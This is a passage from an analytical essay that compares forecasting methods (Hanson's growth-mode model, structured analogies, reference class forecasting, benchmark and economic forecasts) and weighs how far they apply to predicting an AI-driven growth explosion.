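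This comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because De Long's series included an allowance for new goods that official figures leave out. That allowance added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 1950 and 2000. Adding the same amount after 2000 makes the actual increase 2.9-fold.

| | Growth of world product, 2000–2025 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's CES fit | 3.8-fold |
| Hanson's four-term sum | 3.1-fold |
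| Official growth rates, adjusted for new goods | 2.9-fold |
| Official growth rates | 2.4-fold |

The CES fit, which produces the two-week forecast, is still far off after the adjustment. The four-term sum, which Hanson liked less, is close. It also did better than the CES fit in his own test on data up to 1900.

The miss counts heavily against the claim that the industrial mode was still speeding up on the fitted schedule. Growth slowed instead, averaging about 3.9 percent a year from 2001 to 2010, 3.5 percent from 2011 to 2019 and about 3 percent since. The doubling time of 6.3 years could still be right if the transition is merely running late. If we change only the date at which industry overtakes farming, from 2020 to 2060, the formula gives a 2.9-fold increase, which matches the adjusted figure. But even with the later date, growth should have risen to about 4.7 percent by 2025 rather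 than fallen.

If industry has instead settled at its current pace, its doubling time is about 20 years. The speed-up from farming to industry then falls from about 145 times to 45, so the past speed-ups no longer closely agree. Dividing 20 years separately by 45 and by Hanson's factor for the farming transition gives a next doubling time of between one and five months, which is still very fast but slower than the original two weeks.

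The miss is almost no evidence about whether a new growth mode will arrive. Hanson claimed only weak support for one within a century, and most of the century is left. His model has no term for the next mode until it starts, so he would have expected a quarter-century of ordinary growth whether or not one was coming.

### What happens when experts use analogies systematically

In the best experiment on forecasting from similar cases, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a dispute over nurses' pay and a hostile takeover, and asked which of several decisions the parties had eventually made. Some experts gave their own judgment. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then turned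 these lists into forecasts by a fixed rule, so that experts could not adjust the forecasts to fit what they already believed.

Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when the experts had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

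This is good evidence that analogies can help, and that much of the benefit comes from following a procedure. It's weaker evidence that analogies explain why the best subgroup did so well, because experts with first-hand knowledge of several similar cases probably know more about the subject in general. Konstantia Litsiou and colleagues later found, in *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2022), that a simplified version of the method also beat unaided judgment among 55 people with some relevant training. In their experiment, pooling analogies in groups improved accuracy further, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration.

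Green had earlier tried another method on the same kind of problem, in which students played the parties to a conflict. Their role-plays matched the real decision about 60 percent of the time. Role-playing is closer to a mechanistic forecast, since it reproduces the interaction that leads to the outcome without consulting any past case. On these conflicts, it worked at least as well as finding precedents, and only experts with good precedents came close to its accuracy.

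### Forecasting budgets from past projects

Reference class forecasting has its strongest record in construction. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Planners who worked from the details of their own project had been underestimating costs for 70 years.

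In 2004 the British transport ministry published guidance on correcting cost estimates using a reference class of past projects, with 46 in the class for rail. A rail planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40 percent to the estimate, and one who wanted an 80 percent chance had to add 57 percent.

Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with two standard alternatives in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. One simulates a project's tasks many times with random delays, and the other extrapolates from the project's progress so far. On real project data, reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration most accurately.

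Reference class forecasts can still be far too low. The method was first used in practice on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated £320 million, and the reference class forecast was £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. The city eventually spent £776 million on a much smaller system than planned. The comparison is loose because the forecasts and the final cost cover different routes, but the correction was in the right direction and probably much too small.

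### From 46 precedents to two

Little of this carries over directly to growth modes. The rail planner has 46 outcomes, and they were measured in the same way. If the next project is exchangeable with them, the chance that its overrun will exceed all 46 is 1 in 47, or about 2 percent. The general rule for n past cases is:

chance that the next case exceeds all the others = 1 / (n + 1)

Even if we grant that transitions are exchangeable, Hanson's two past speed-ups, by factors of about 145 and 250, give only a one in three chance that the next will fall between them. There is also a one in three chance that it will be larger than both, and the same chance that it will be smaller than both. The two cases don't limit how far outside that range it could fall.

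Green and Armstrong's best experts had an easier task than a forecaster comparing AI with farming, although conflicts look like a more promising comparison because those experts often had only two or three analogies. They were choosing from a short list of possible decisions, and someone had already established that each conflict ended in one of them. They also drew on an enormous number of past disputes in which people bargained, threatened and gave way for familiar reasons, so the generalization behind the analogy was, in Bartha's terms, fairly well tested. The AI forecaster has to supply the possible outcomes as well as the precedents, and has no comparable body of past economic transitions.

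The procedure does carry over to economic transitions. A forecaster can list the candidate cases before looking at their growth rates, rate their similarity on stated grounds, and set the rule that turns them into a forecast. The rest of the evidence is about cases that are numerous or well understood, and economic transitions are neither.

Reference classes do well in the construction record partly because planners' own estimates are so biased, whether from optimism or from a wish to get projects approved. They might have less of an advantage over a mechanistic forecast by someone with no stake in the answer.

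### Forecasts of what machines can do

Some of the oldest mechanistic forecasts that we can now score are about computer hardware. Hanson cites predictions from the late 1990s that a desktop computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain in the mid-2020s, and that computers might then replace most human labour. One came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain's power at about 100 trillion operations a second. A graphics card that Nvidia released in January 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly that many. If we accept Moravec's estimate for the brain, the hardware forecast was accurate to within a year or two, about a quarter of a century ahead.

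Computers have not replaced most human labour, so the forecast of the input's economic effect was at least premature. Yet the same people had used the same reasoning to forecast the input itself very accurately.

Chip design also shows what knowledge of causes can add to a forecast based on a trend. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose for decades and then stalled around 2004. Engineers had described the main cause, current leaking through transistors as they shrink, as early as 1974. The industry's 2001 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could arrive by 2003. No curve fitted to past clock speeds would have given that warning. But the tables in the same roadmaps still listed ever higher speeds until 2007, perhaps because the industry meant them as targets. The engineers knew what might stop speeds from rising, but not whether someone would solve the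 problem.

Most early forecasts of AI progress by outsiders were too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best system to solve 12.7 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 6.9 percent, but it solved 50.3 percent (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting*). Their forecast was also too low for a broad test of academic knowledge (57 percent, against an actual score of 68 percent), and too high for a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

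The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which forecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of very fast growth, also included short-range questions. The institute scored the answers to these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On four AI benchmarks, the forecasters with strong track records gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the AI experts gave them 24.6 percent. The forecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

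The experts did better than the forecasters, but neither group did well. The forecasters had a good record on politics and economics, but they still underestimated a technology that was improving quickly, probably partly because they relied on base rates from ordinary events.

Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a February 2026 review by two of the same authors, found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The review covers less than a year, all of it before automated research starts to accelerate progress in the scenario, so it tests the scenario's starting speed but not its feedback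 loop.

The most precise successful forecasts have been of narrow quantities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It extrapolated from a tested pattern, supported by many closely related cases. The forecast did not cover how much GPT-4 would be worth to an employer.

### Forecasts of growth

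Someone who correctly foresaw AI's progress since 2022 could easily have been wrong about the economy. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 appeared, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 2.8 percent for that year, 3.0 percent for 2024 and about 3 percent five years ahead. Actual growth in 2023 and 2024 was between 3.3 and 3.5 percent. The IMF's forecasts for those two years were a little too low, but a forecast that AI would raise world growth to 5 percent by then would have been much further off.

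A forecast that growth will stay near its recent average is right in most years, whatever the forecaster thinks about technology, so its success is little evidence of skill in forecasting AI. The same forecast would also be right in nearly every year before a growth explosion.

Other events can also hide AI's effect in the short run, so total growth could fall even if AI were doing what optimists predicted. Zawya (2026) reports that growth was an estimated 3.0 percent in 2025 on the United Nations' measure, which is lower because it uses market exchange rates. In January 2026 the UN forecast 2.7 percent for the year, but by mid-year it had cut this to 2.5 percent because of conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices. UN economists listed AI-driven trade and investment among the factors supporting growth.

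Economists have also overestimated growth. In January 2001, after computers had helped productivity grow quickly for five years, the US Congressional Budget Office projected that the American economy would grow by about 3 percent a year over the next decade. It grew by about 1.6 percent a year. The 2008 financial crisis, which no one could have predicted from a model of computing, explains a large part of the gap. But productivity growth had begun to slow before the crisis. The projection relied on a plausible mechanism and a few years of fast growth, and people interpreting American productivity since 2022 have the same kinds of evidence.

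The bolder growth forecasts have not been tested yet. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030, the bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's runs until 2033, and the full automation that Erdil and Besiroglu analyse has not happened. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more accurate than the forecasters about benchmarks, and they also gave a higher chance of very fast growth. Their accuracy on benchmarks supports their judgment of how fast AI will improve, but it cannot substitute for a test of their growth forecasts, which also depend on whether firms will reorganise and whether weak links will hold output back. The tournament did not score anyone on those questions.

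It helps to split such a forecast into two parts:

chance of fast growth through AI = chance of the capability × chance of fast growth if AI has it

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly every job by some date, and a 20 percent chance that explosive growth will soon follow if it can. The chance of both is 10 percent. If good news about AI raises the first estimate to 90 percent, the chance of both rises to 18 percent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about whether explosive growth would follow, and benchmark scores are not direct evidence about that.

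### Using the methods together

Averaging forecasts usually improves accuracy. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons and found that a simple average had errors about 12.5 percent smaller than those of the typical individual forecast. Averaging helps because the forecasts' errors partly cancel, so it helps less when they share data or assumptions. The gain can also disappear if one forecast is far off. Averaging von Foerster's figure for 2000 with the United Nations projection gives about 6.6 billion, which is less accurate than the projection alone. Averaging his figure of 29 billion for 2020 with any sensible projection would have been pointless.

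Forecasts also depend on how models are combined. The usual Bayesian method gives each model a probability of being the correct one, and as data accumulate it tends to put all its weight on whichever model comes closest. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith et al., 2011) found that weighting mixtures of models did better on machine-learning problems. The test used thousands of examples, which growth forecasters will never have, but the reason for the result applies more widely. If growth partly follows an old trend and partly responds to a new technology, neither model is correct on its own, so a forecaster shouldn't have to choose one.

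The cases above suggest using the two methods for different purposes. History was most useful as a default over short periods, for population until the 1980s and for world growth nearly all the time, and as a check on planners who trusted the details of their own plans. Knowledge of causes was most useful for identifying what could end a trend, such as falling births or leaking transistors, but was much less reliable for predicting when. A forecaster could start from steady growth, assign some probability to a transition based on the longer record, and specify in advance which observations would change the forecast.

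No experiment has tested this combination on an event as rare as a new growth mode. The support for it comes from forecasts about projects, conflicts, benchmarks and population, which could eventually be checked. Using it to forecast an AI takeoff is reasonable, but we can't assume the forecasts will be as accurate as they were in those fields.
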